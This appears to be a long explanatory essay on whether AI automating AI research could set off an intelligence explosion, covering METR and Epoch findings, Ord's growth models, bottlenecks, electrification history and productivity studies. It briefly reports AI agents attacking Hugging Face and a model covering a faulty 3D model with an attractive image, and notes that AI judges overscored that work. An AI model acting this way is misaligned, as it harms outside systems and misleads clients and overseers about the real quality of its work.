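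A better measure is how fast the AI systems themselves improve. After examining confidential data at Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR reported in November 2026 that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

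These figures are uncertain. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3 times. She reports that the philosopher Toby Ord estimates from the same test scores that progress is only 1.4 times as fast, because one of the models came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. The scores also cover only tasks that are easy to grade. METR says that other evidence supports its higher estimate, but Anthropic removed much of that evidence from the public version. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

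AI progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI's own contribution. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new method like that might give progress only a one-time boost. METR thinks a breakthrough of this kind could have started the acceleration at Anthropic but could not explain why it has lasted.

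Anthropic promised to add safety measures once AI enabled it to make two years' progress in one. According to Rodriguez, the company said in its latest stock market filing that it had reached that pace, based partly on what it expects from its next models. In July, it had described Claude Opus 5 as "not close to substituting" for its research staff. Both statements can be true, because an AI assistant can double the pace of research without being able to do the research alone.

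Rodriguez reports that AI has also helped to settle a mathematical problem that had been unsolved for 87 years. She cites METR's observation that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not been rising much faster than before, even though solutions have begun to appear to some of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Mathematics suits machines because they can check a proof without running an experiment.

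### What people still do

People still choose most of the problems. In one project, Anthropic gave AI agents an open question about whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored answers on a scale from 0%, the weaker model's performance, to 100%, the stronger model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people chose the question and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

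OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar division of labour. By mid-August 2026, the company's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human research staff, but high-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

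In March 2026, AI did about 1% of Anthropic's research and development on its own, with only broad human oversight. By August it did 26%, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). But CNA reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

How far AI could carry on AI research without people depends partly on how much of that research requires judgement. Anthropic argues that great insights arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI does well. AI's judgement also seems to be improving. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a bad next step, showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Its best model suggested a better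 step than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the test included only bad human choices, it is weak evidence about whether AI has better judgement in general, but it does show improvement.

If people still set the direction of research, they would limit how much AI could speed it up. Suppose setting direction used to take 5% of a researcher's time and machines now did everything else instantly. Each researcher could then direct at most 20 times as many projects, and that limit would remain unless machines took over some of the directing too.

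People can also still stop research done by AI. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. When it restricted work on one of these models in August, the computing power devoted to that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved most of it to other models.

### Why low returns slow growth but don't cap it

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks what could happen once AI does the research. A common starting point is the equation

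dA/dt = kA^r

where A is some measure of AI capability, k is a constant and r is the returns parameter. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, and A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed. If r is below 1, it less than doubles it.

The equation follows from a slightly more general version of the model that Jones applied to falling population. If L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher,

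dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling their number multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, which is less than two if they duplicate one another's work. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

When AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it. Ord follows recent economic models in letting A stand for this efficiency, so L = CA. Substituting this gives

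dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays constant, this reduces to the first equation, with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the gain from extra AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at an initial rate of 20% a year. If r = 1.25, then A = 1/(1 − 0.05t)⁴, which becomes infinite after 20 years. If r = 0.75, then A = (1 + 0.05t)⁴, which keeps growing but always stays finite.

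| Returns parameter r | Capability after 20 years | Capability after 100 years | Growth rate after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 times | 21 times | 1% a year |
| 0.5 | 9 times | 121 times | 2% a year |
| 0.75 | 16 times | about 1,300 times | 3% a year |
| 1 | 55 times | about 490 million times | 20% a year |
| 1.25 | infinite | – | – |

Low returns therefore slow the growth of A but do not limit how high it can go. This holds even when r is strongly negative, although significant growth might then take longer than the age of the universe. The result gives some support to claims of inevitability, because machines with poor returns would still pass any given level if they could keep working for long enough.

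But a singularity requires capability to rise rapidly as well as reach a high level. With r = 0.75, the machines would at first take almost four years to double their capability. After a century, the next doubling would take about 23 years, slightly longer than each doubling of the world economy has taken since the 1960s. The machines might eventually become superintelligent without an explosion, as in Hanson's objection to Chalmers.

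The lack of a ceiling also comes from the form of the equation. Ord notes that a power of A never falls to zero, however large A becomes, so diminishing returns alone cannot stop growth in such a model. With a different equation, capability could level off. If the speed of improvement were f(A) − f(A)²/K, for example, it would drop to zero as f(A) approached K. Walsh's example, in which each generation gains half as much as the one before, also has a limit. The real ceiling might come from the available hardware, the training data or the whole approach of using neural networks, and it might be far below the limits of intelligence itself.

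Ord adds that a model in which A measures efficiency describes an explosion of labour more than an explosion of intelligence. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could produce 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, in a day. If AI needs about 500,000 tokens to do a human researcher's daily work, that equals 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's AI. Even with that much labour, competent researchers may never have some ideas that a brilliant researcher would.

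### How short each round can get

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out a simple version of the feedback loop in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so they think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling. The one after that takes six months. As Ord explains, the total time is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

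so within four years there would be infinitely many doublings.

Solomonoff's version assumes that every doubling requires the same amount of research, which Moore's law contradicts. Bloom and colleagues found a β of about 0.2 for chips, which means each doubling needs about 15% more research than the last. If speed rises in step with chip density, each doubling then takes 57% as long as the one before instead of 50%, and the total time rises only from 4 years to about 4.7. With their much higher β for the whole economy, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. Machines might therefore accelerate quickly if improving chips were enough, but they would slow down if they needed progress across the whole economy.

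A more basic problem is that each round takes some minimum time. Engineers have to design a chip, build it and install it before AI can run on it. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that growth can reach infinity only if this time shrinks towards zero fast enough for all the rounds to add up to a finite total. Halving it each round is fast enough, but rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum has no limit.

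The size of the gains makes little difference to this result. If every round takes a year, only ten rounds fit into ten years, and A will still be finite however much each round multiplies it. But if the rounds get shorter fast enough, A goes to infinity in a finite time even when each round adds only the same small amount. An equation like dA/dt = kA^r doesn't separate the size of each gain from the time it takes, because it treats improvement as continuous.

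Ord thinks each round of AI improvement probably has a minimum length. Developing a successor to the machines that print advanced chips could take decades, while improving the way a model learns from its training data takes months. AI can rewrite the software that organises its own work in seconds, but such changes would probably soon stop helping unless the model itself improved. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more, though developers can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

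If Solomonoff's doublings could never take less than three months, his machines would be 32 times as fast as at the start after four years, rather than infinitely fast. After that they would double in speed four times a year, and by the tenth year they would be more than 500 million times as fast, if nothing else stopped them. So a minimum doubling time turns the acceleration into rapid exponential growth, which could easily be fast enough for a technological singularity. Ord expects such growth to level off eventually as it approaches some limit. He also points out that AI that made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would still bring a decade's progress every year.

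It may be hard to tell whether AI progress is heading for a singularity or only accelerating. Ord shows that growth can keep accelerating forever without ever reaching infinity. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising like this, the total would become enormous but always stay finite. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* also warns that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out.

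### Estimates of the returns

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone, with the amount of hardware fixed. They assumed that AI had already taken over all AI research. Many estimates of whether progress would accelerate use the ratio λ/β instead of Ord's r, but the answer is the same because λ/β is above 1 exactly when r is above 1.

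Chan and colleagues report Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of the ratio for three areas of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which favours acceleration. But for two of the areas, the plausible range extends well below 1, in one case to 0.38.

Averaging the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so Ord's r would be about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality would then take about 76% as long as the last. If the first took four and a half months, as recent trends suggest, nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then, AI would be improving ten times as fast as today.

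An average λ of 1.40 looks suspiciously high. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, even though researchers usually duplicate some of one another's work. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more computing, which would make the returns look too high. The estimates also leave out some kinds of software improvement, which would make them too low. Measuring labour by counting published authors could distort the result in either direction.

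In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models AI as able to perform a growing share of research tasks, while people have to do the rest. He objects to treating labour as a single quantity because this implies that enough first-year computing students could outdo the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli finds that an explosion requires AI both to become more efficient, so that the same computers can do more research, and to become able to do more kinds of task. If AI only becomes more efficient, progress is eventually held up by the tasks that only people can do, and if it only gains new abilities, a fixed amount of computing is spread over more and more tasks.

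He calculates a return for each kind of progress, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. His estimate for the range of tasks is 3.45, with a plausible range of 0.60 to 8.22, while his estimate for efficiency is only 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. Almost half of the uncertainty came from the speed at which AI becomes more efficient, on which existing estimates differ about tenfold. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

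Tadepalli's result is useful for judging the inevitability claim because he holds both computing power and the number of human researchers constant. If the returns are high enough, progress can accelerate without people contributing more. People would still have to contribute something, since his model never automates the last few tasks.

### Whether experiments would hold machines back

These estimates leave out the computing power that researchers need to test ideas. A million AI researchers could propose a million changes to a training method, but each change needs a trial. If a convincing trial takes 1% as much computing as a full training run, a company with enough computers for ten full runs a year can carry out at most 1,000 trials, however many researchers it has. A more efficient training method reduces the computing needed for trials and full runs in the same proportion, but if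 the company uses the savings to train more capable models, the limit stays at 1,000 trials.

Chan and colleagues cite work by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu which suggests that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Some methods work well in small models but fail in large ones, so small experiments can mislead. But researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, and AI might learn to do this better. It might also find improvements by reasoning alone.

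The evidence from inside companies is mixed. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow Anthropic over the next year, but only Anthropic and METR can see the analysis. OpenAI says that computing power already limits its progress and may limit it more as AI removes other obstacles. A year without a bottleneck would be weak evidence that an intelligence explosion could happen with fixed hardware, because both companies have been adding computers rapidly.

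Data could be another limit. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI can produce its own practice problems and check the answers, so it depends less and less on people, but in biology it has to wait for cells to grow. Ord doubts that today's methods would work well, even with unlimited computing, in fields without a clear rule for grading answers.

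### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that self-improving machines could quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. When he first made the argument in 2022, there was hardly any direct evidence of AI speeding up its own development. METR's finding is the kind of evidence he asked for, but a doubling of speed at one company over about a year is much less than the sustained acceleration the claim requires.

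Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find, citing the falling research productivity behind Moore's law. If each improvement takes more work than the last, self-improvement should soon become hard to sustain. Supporters of an intelligence explosion reply that their models already include this difficulty, as β, and that AI research differs from earlier research because each improvement also adds researchers. Denser chips did not supply more chip designers, so companies had to hire them to keep density doubling. The estimates of returns do not settle whether the extra AI researchers would be enough to offset the growing difficulty.

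This objection is a more serious problem for Chalmers's argument. In his proportionality thesis, he claims that more intelligent systems are at least proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, which roughly amounts to assuming that r is at least 1. Nothing about intelligence guarantees this, so researchers have to measure r, and its value could change as the easiest improvements run out.

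Thorstad also objects that bottlenecks limit progress. If one essential step stays slow, speeding up the others brings smaller and smaller gains. Tadepalli's model includes this effect and still allows an explosion, provided that machines take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues report that Davidson, Basil Halperin and others found the same in 2026 for a loop that includes both hardware and software. Nobody has measured which tasks will remain hard to automate, or how much they will slow the rest.

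Thorstad also points to physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the supply of energy. His critics mostly agree that growth must end somewhere, and Chan and colleagues accept that returns will eventually fall below 1. The two sides disagree about how much progress is possible before then. If the limits lie thousands of times above today's capability, machines could become superintelligent well before reaching them.

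Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence rises much more slowly than the hardware or software behind it. Thompson and colleagues, for example, found that exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains at chess. Ord replies that this depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chess ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, so if AI's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a given opponent rise exponentially, and neither description is more correct. The same problem affects any general scale of intelligence.

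Ord's reply weakens Thorstad's objection but does not show that rapid gains are likely. If 1,000 times as much computing made AI only slightly better at the things people care about, it would not matter that the same gains could be plotted as a steep curve. The most useful test is whether the gains let machines solve problems that people can't. AI's part in settling an 87-year-old problem suggests that they sometimes do, at least in mathematics.

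### If the human economy declines

The constant k in Ord's equation includes computing power, which people currently supply by making chips, building data centres and running power stations. If people stopped inventing but kept replacing worn-out equipment, computing power would stay constant, and machine research could go on as in the earlier table. Machines that had taken over research would therefore still need people to do this work, but would not need further human progress.

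Suppose instead that the human economy shrinks and hardware's contribution to research falls by 5% a year. The equation becomes

dA/dt = k × e^(−0.05t) × A^r

With r = 0.75 and growth starting at 20% a year, Jones's formula for a shrinking workforce applies, with 1 − r in place of his β. The ceiling is

(1 + 0.25 × 0.2/0.05)⁴ = 16 times

the starting level. The low returns that only slowed progress when hardware was constant now produce a cap.

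| Yearly fall in hardware's contribution | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No ceiling | No ceiling | Infinite after 20 years |
| 2% | Ceiling at 150 times | Ceiling at 22,000 times | Infinite after 26 years |
| 5% | Ceiling at 16 times | Ceiling at 55 times | No ceiling; steady 20% growth |
| 10% | Ceiling at 5 times | Ceiling at 7 times | Ceiling at 16 times |

High returns help only if the decline is slow enough. Progress has a ceiling if hardware's contribution falls faster than (r − 1) times the initial growth rate. With r = 1.25, a fall of 5% a year exactly cancels the acceleration. A fall of 10% a year would not be extreme, since about a tenth of chips would fail every year if they lasted ten years on average and nobody made new ones.

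With the averages that Chan and colleagues use, growth is so fast that it would reach a ceiling only if hardware's contribution fell by about half every year. A declining population could never cause such a rapid fall, and even a long depression probably couldn't. Only something like a war or a general power failure would be quick enough. Human decline is therefore a serious threat to machine progress if returns are low and progress is slow, but it hardly matters if an explosion takes only a few years.

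Fewer people would also mean fewer human researchers, which would matter as long as some tasks needed them. Tadepalli's model can be applied to machines that can do 90% of research tasks and have unlimited computing. Using his figure for how easily AI can substitute for people, they could raise total research to at most about 370 times what the human researchers could do alone. Halving the number of human researchers would halve that limit. But machines could make up the loss by doing about 92.4% of the tasks instead of 90%, so losing researchers would be much easier to overcome than losing chips.

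Machines could stop depending on human industry by running it themselves. AI already helps to design chips, and better robots could eventually take over the factories. More capable AI would then produce more hardware as well as better software, which would strengthen the feedback loop. But machines would also have to mine and refine materials, maintain the power grid and repair one another. Weinersmith's estimate that a self-sufficient Mars colony would need about a million people gives a rough idea of how many kinds of work they would have to learn. How soon they could do it depends partly on limits in the wider economy, such as the years it takes to build new equipment.

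Machines could pass the takeover point and still depend on human electricians. During that period, a collapse could end machine research, just as an earlier collapse could have prevented it. If the power failed everywhere and nobody repaired the grid, the research would stop within days, however high its returns had been.

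## Factory electrification and AI at work as tests of economic and psychological limits

Machines that did research very quickly might not change the rest of the economy quickly. Companies keep old equipment that still works, and people take time to change their habits or to trust a machine with something important. These economic and psychological limits might only slow what follows the takeover point, or they might also restrict how far it can go. American factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, and there is now some evidence about AI to compare with that.

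### Electric motors in steam-age factories

By the late 1980s, companies had spent heavily on computers, but economists could find little effect on productivity. The economic historian Paul David thought the history of electricity might explain why. New York and London had power stations by 1881, according to History News Network, and American manufacturers probably began to drive machines with electric motors two years later. But as David (1990) pointed out in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, motors still supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899. They took about two more decades to supply half.

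In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the machines to the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how this arrangement restricted the work. The shafts turned all day even when most machines were idle, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the order of the work.

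Factory owners at first used electric motors to turn the same shafts that steam engines had turned. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. Some owners later gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The large gains came when owners put a motor on every machine. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories and alter one department without stopping the others.

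For some three decades, American manufacturers' productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital, grew less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). Over the same period, the electric share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so the increase probably had a common cause.

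David and Wright think manufacturers waited to electrify mainly because their old factories still worked. Suppose an old steam-powered factory costs $80 per unit of output to run, while a new electric one would cost $60 per unit to run plus $30 for the building and machines. Anyone starting from nothing would build the electric factory, but an owner who has already paid for the old one saves $10 a unit by keeping it. If cheaper power and better layouts cut the new factory's running cost to $45, its total cost falls to $75 and the owner replaces the old one. Electricity did become much cheaper after about 1914, when large regional power companies took over from small local plants.

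Habit also played a part. The engineer H. C. Spaulding complained that manufacturers did not yet see electricity as a way to distribute power inside a factory. They thought of a motor as a replacement for a steam engine, so they put it where the engine had been.

But electricity explains only part of the surge. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. This gave employers more reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. Without this change, the gains might have been smaller or come later, so forty years is not a standard waiting time for a new technology.

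The old buildings and habits only delayed the gains from electrification, which arrived once manufacturers replaced the buildings and changed the habits. Believers in an inevitable singularity can cite this as evidence, although economists study electrification because it succeeded, so it may not be typical. It is also a poor guide to an intelligence explosion, in which AI would design better AI, because electric motors did not design their successors.

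### What AI has changed for programmers

Programmers adopted AI earlier than most other workers, and they leave detailed records of their work. They save it in small sets of changes called commits, then group the commits into pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague normally checks before they become part of the program. Finally, they publish a new version, or release.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code, to agents that complete whole tasks unattended.

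| Stage of the work | Amount after adopting all the AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people, who still have to review the code and decide what to publish. Customers may be another limit. The number of new apps in the main app stores rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet. The data leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves.

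Results from inside one company look more favourable. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined records from 802 of the firm's developers. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, but reached that level only in the tenth month. Very little changed when the order went out. Developers' output rose about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising with practice.

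AI caused only part of the increase, and the main estimate of its effect is a rise of 46%. The firm was also an unusually favourable test case because it didn't limit its developers' use of the tools. Its monthly spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

As in the factories, the gains were largest where the existing setup imposed the fewest constraints. AI raised output by about 44% in collections of code that the firm had started since 2022. In older ones, output rose by about 12%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. But the whole change took less than a year. Programmers can rewrite a routine in an afternoon, whereas a manufacturer has to pay for a new building, so electrification may greatly overstate the delay to expect for work done entirely on computers.

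### Freelance work

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI on a much wider range of work. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. AI agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancers, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

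In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

This is very fast progress on work that people pay for, but a freelance project is easier to hand over to AI than a job. The index leaves out physical work and projects that require dealing with other people. Each project also comes with complete instructions, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants. These differences may explain the less favourable result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work and found that none met the organisation's standard for its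 employees.

The index also measures what AI can do, and clients may keep hiring people for years after AI could do the work. Similarly, factory owners could have bought a motor for every machine long before most of them did.

### Tasks that stay slow

If people still do 10% of the work at their old speed, output per hour can rise at most tenfold, however fast the rest becomes. A product that used to take ten hours would still take one hour of human work. More generally, if a share s of the work stays at human speed and machines do the rest k times as fast, output per hour rises to

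1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times its old level. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a faster processor will speed up a whole program.

| Share of work left at human speed | Rest becomes 10 times as fast | Rest becomes 100 times as fast | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
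| 0% | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |

Economists call such slow tasks weak links. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) applied the idea to AI, and Charles Jones returned to it in 2026. According to Demirer and colleagues' summary of this work, fully automating some tasks raises output only to a limited extent if the remaining tasks are still necessary.

The tenfold limit also assumes that people who no longer do the fast work can move to the slow work. If only the original 10% of the staff can do the slow work, and every product needs as much of it as before, output can't rise. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

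How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, production requires the two inputs in fixed proportions. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for almost none of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the code AI helps produce and the human effort at the next stage, so the two are poor substitutes.

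For illustration, suppose that work from the previous stage, x, and human effort, h, count equally and that both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the output of a stage is

((x⁻³ + h⁻³)/2)^(−1/3)

If AI makes the supply of code unlimited and human effort stays the same, x⁻³ falls to zero and output rises to 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. When that output feeds into another stage with the same human effort, the final gain is only 10%. Extra code soon adds almost nothing to output unless people also check it faster or machines do the checking.

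AI is already taking over some of the checking. At the same firm, the share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, though reversals would not reveal code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

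A slow task therefore caps output only while people have to do it. Aghion, Jones and Jones also consider steady automation, in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. If that fraction is 5%, the human share of tasks halves about every 13.5 years, and the highest possible gain doubles in the same time. Output could then keep growing by about 5% a year, which is fast for a rich country but far from explosive. Growth would speed up only if machines took over the remaining tasks at an increasing rate, or took over all of them.

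Weak links are a serious problem for Kurzweil's sense of a singularity, because even superintelligent machines would have to wait for building permits, crops and clinical trials. For Good's intelligence explosion, only the slow tasks inside AI research matter. Machines could become far more intelligent than people while work such as plumbing and surgery still limited total output.

### Economists' tests for a singularity

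Cheaper computing can also have less and less effect on the economy if people don't want much more of it. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), a blog post by the economist John Quiggin, describes two possible results of Moore's law. Computers might keep doing mostly the same things at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to growth would shrink towards zero. Or digital technology might take over one industry after another, as it had with photography and music, and each would start improving as fast as computers do.

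Quiggin thought the outcome depended on the elasticity of demand for computing, which is the percentage rise in the amount people buy when the price falls by 1%. As computing gets cheaper, people spend more on it if the elasticity is above 1, which raises computing's share of the economy, and less if it is below 1. Only a value very close to 1 would keep growth at its familiar rate, so he called the result a knife-edge.

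Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, so that it falls about a thousandfold over 20 years. With an elasticity of e, spending on computing is multiplied by 1,000^(e − 1). Spending falls to a quarter of its old level if e is 0.8 and rises fourfold if e is 1.2. In the second case, a sector that began at 3% of the economy would end at about 11% if the rest of the economy stayed the same size.

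*Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), a revised version of the argument, put the elasticity slightly above 1. Quiggin was not convinced that a singularity was near, but he took the chance of very fast growth seriously. Recent purchases of AI chips look much more responsive to price. Between early 2024 and the end of 2025, the price of computing fell by about 60% and the amount customers bought rose almost sevenfold. If the lower price had been the only cause, the elasticity would have been about 2. But buyers were also responding to better AI and hopes of future profit, so the true figure is probably lower.

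An elasticity below 1 would remove one source of rapid growth without stopping growth in the rest of the economy. It could therefore cap computing's effect on the economy and prevent a singularity in Kurzweil's sense. An intelligence explosion might still happen, since researchers would have plenty of cheap computing, but chip makers might earn too little to pay for further improvements.

The economist William Nordhaus (2021) proposed a broader set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* His argument depends mainly on whether computers and software can replace labour. If the elasticity of substitution between these technologies and labour is above 1, an economy can keep raising output by adding computers, even without more workers. Growth then accelerates, and the owners of capital receive a growing share of income. If the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes the scarce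 input and workers' share of income rises.

Nordhaus therefore looked for signs such as faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to capital, and computers and software making up a rising share of capital. Most were missing, and the others were changing so slowly that he concluded a singularity was not near.

His data come from before the AI boom, and several of the results could look different now. The elasticity of 0.25 in software would still be evidence against a singularity if it held across the economy and machines did not take over the later stages. But these tests measure how fast the economy grows, so they could detect an intelligence explosion that began in a laboratory only after it had affected wages, profits or output.

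### Habit, distrust and the wish for people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make the fullest case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate processes. Methods can improve within months, but adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades, as electricity's did.

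Habit looks like the easiest of these obstacles to overcome. The developers whom He and colleagues followed became more productive over months as they learned to use AI, and new employees may never learn the old way of working. Where managers won't change, new firms can take their customers. If firms that rely on AI start with 1% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to everybody else's doubles each year, they will have half the market in less than seven years. If the ratio grows by 30% a year, they will need about 17. Habit therefore delays the adoption of AI, perhaps for a long time where new firms are hard to start, as in banking or medicine.

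Distrust can be more reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In one Remote Labor Index project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced an attractive image of a building to cover up a faulty 3D model, according to The Decoder. AI judges also scored that system's work almost three times too high. A client who skips the human check would sometimes pay for a faulty model.

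If machines become more reliable, this kind of distrust should fade. At the software firm, it seems to have faded quickly. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote any comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and many reviewers simply approved what they received. But programmers can undo a bad change within minutes, whereas doctors and judges can't always undo their mistakes. People therefore have good reason to demand much more evidence before letting a machine make medical or legal decisions. A serious accident could also bring distrust back, or lead to public opposition and bans.

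Some customers will want a human to do the work however good the machines are, because the human is part of what they are paying for. Computers have played chess better than any person for decades, yet audiences still follow human champions and show little interest in games between programs. Many people may feel the same about teachers, priests, nurses or actors.

The wish for human service may therefore limit how much work machines take over. If such service always made up a tenth of the work, and people never got faster at it, output could never rise more than tenfold. This limit would not make the machines any less intelligent. Economic statistics could also understate the gain, since people with almost free goods might be far better off than a tenfold rise in output suggests.

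These limits count most against Kurzweil's singularity, because speed is part of its definition. If people adopted a thousandfold improvement in technology over ten years, the gain would average about 100% a year, compared with about 7% a year over a century. The slower gain would still be remarkable, but each generation would have time to get used to it. Slow adoption would matter less for Vinge's loss of foresight, which comes from the gap between human and superhuman minds.

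### Whether machines have to wait for customers

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI research doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt AI. An AI company can use a new model as soon as it works, whereas manufacturers who relied on steam had to be persuaded to buy electric motors. Anthropic and OpenAI already have AI write most of their code, although most of the economy has changed far less. If an intelligence explosion happened inside such a company, how quickly hospitals and law firms adopt AI would make little difference to it.

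AI companies still depend on customers and investors to pay for their computers. Suppose customers cover half the cost of a company's research computing, and slow adoption halves their payments. The company then has three-quarters as much computing, and if its progress depends only on computing, each step takes a third longer. The slowdown becomes more serious if investors stop paying for the other half because they conclude that customers will never come.

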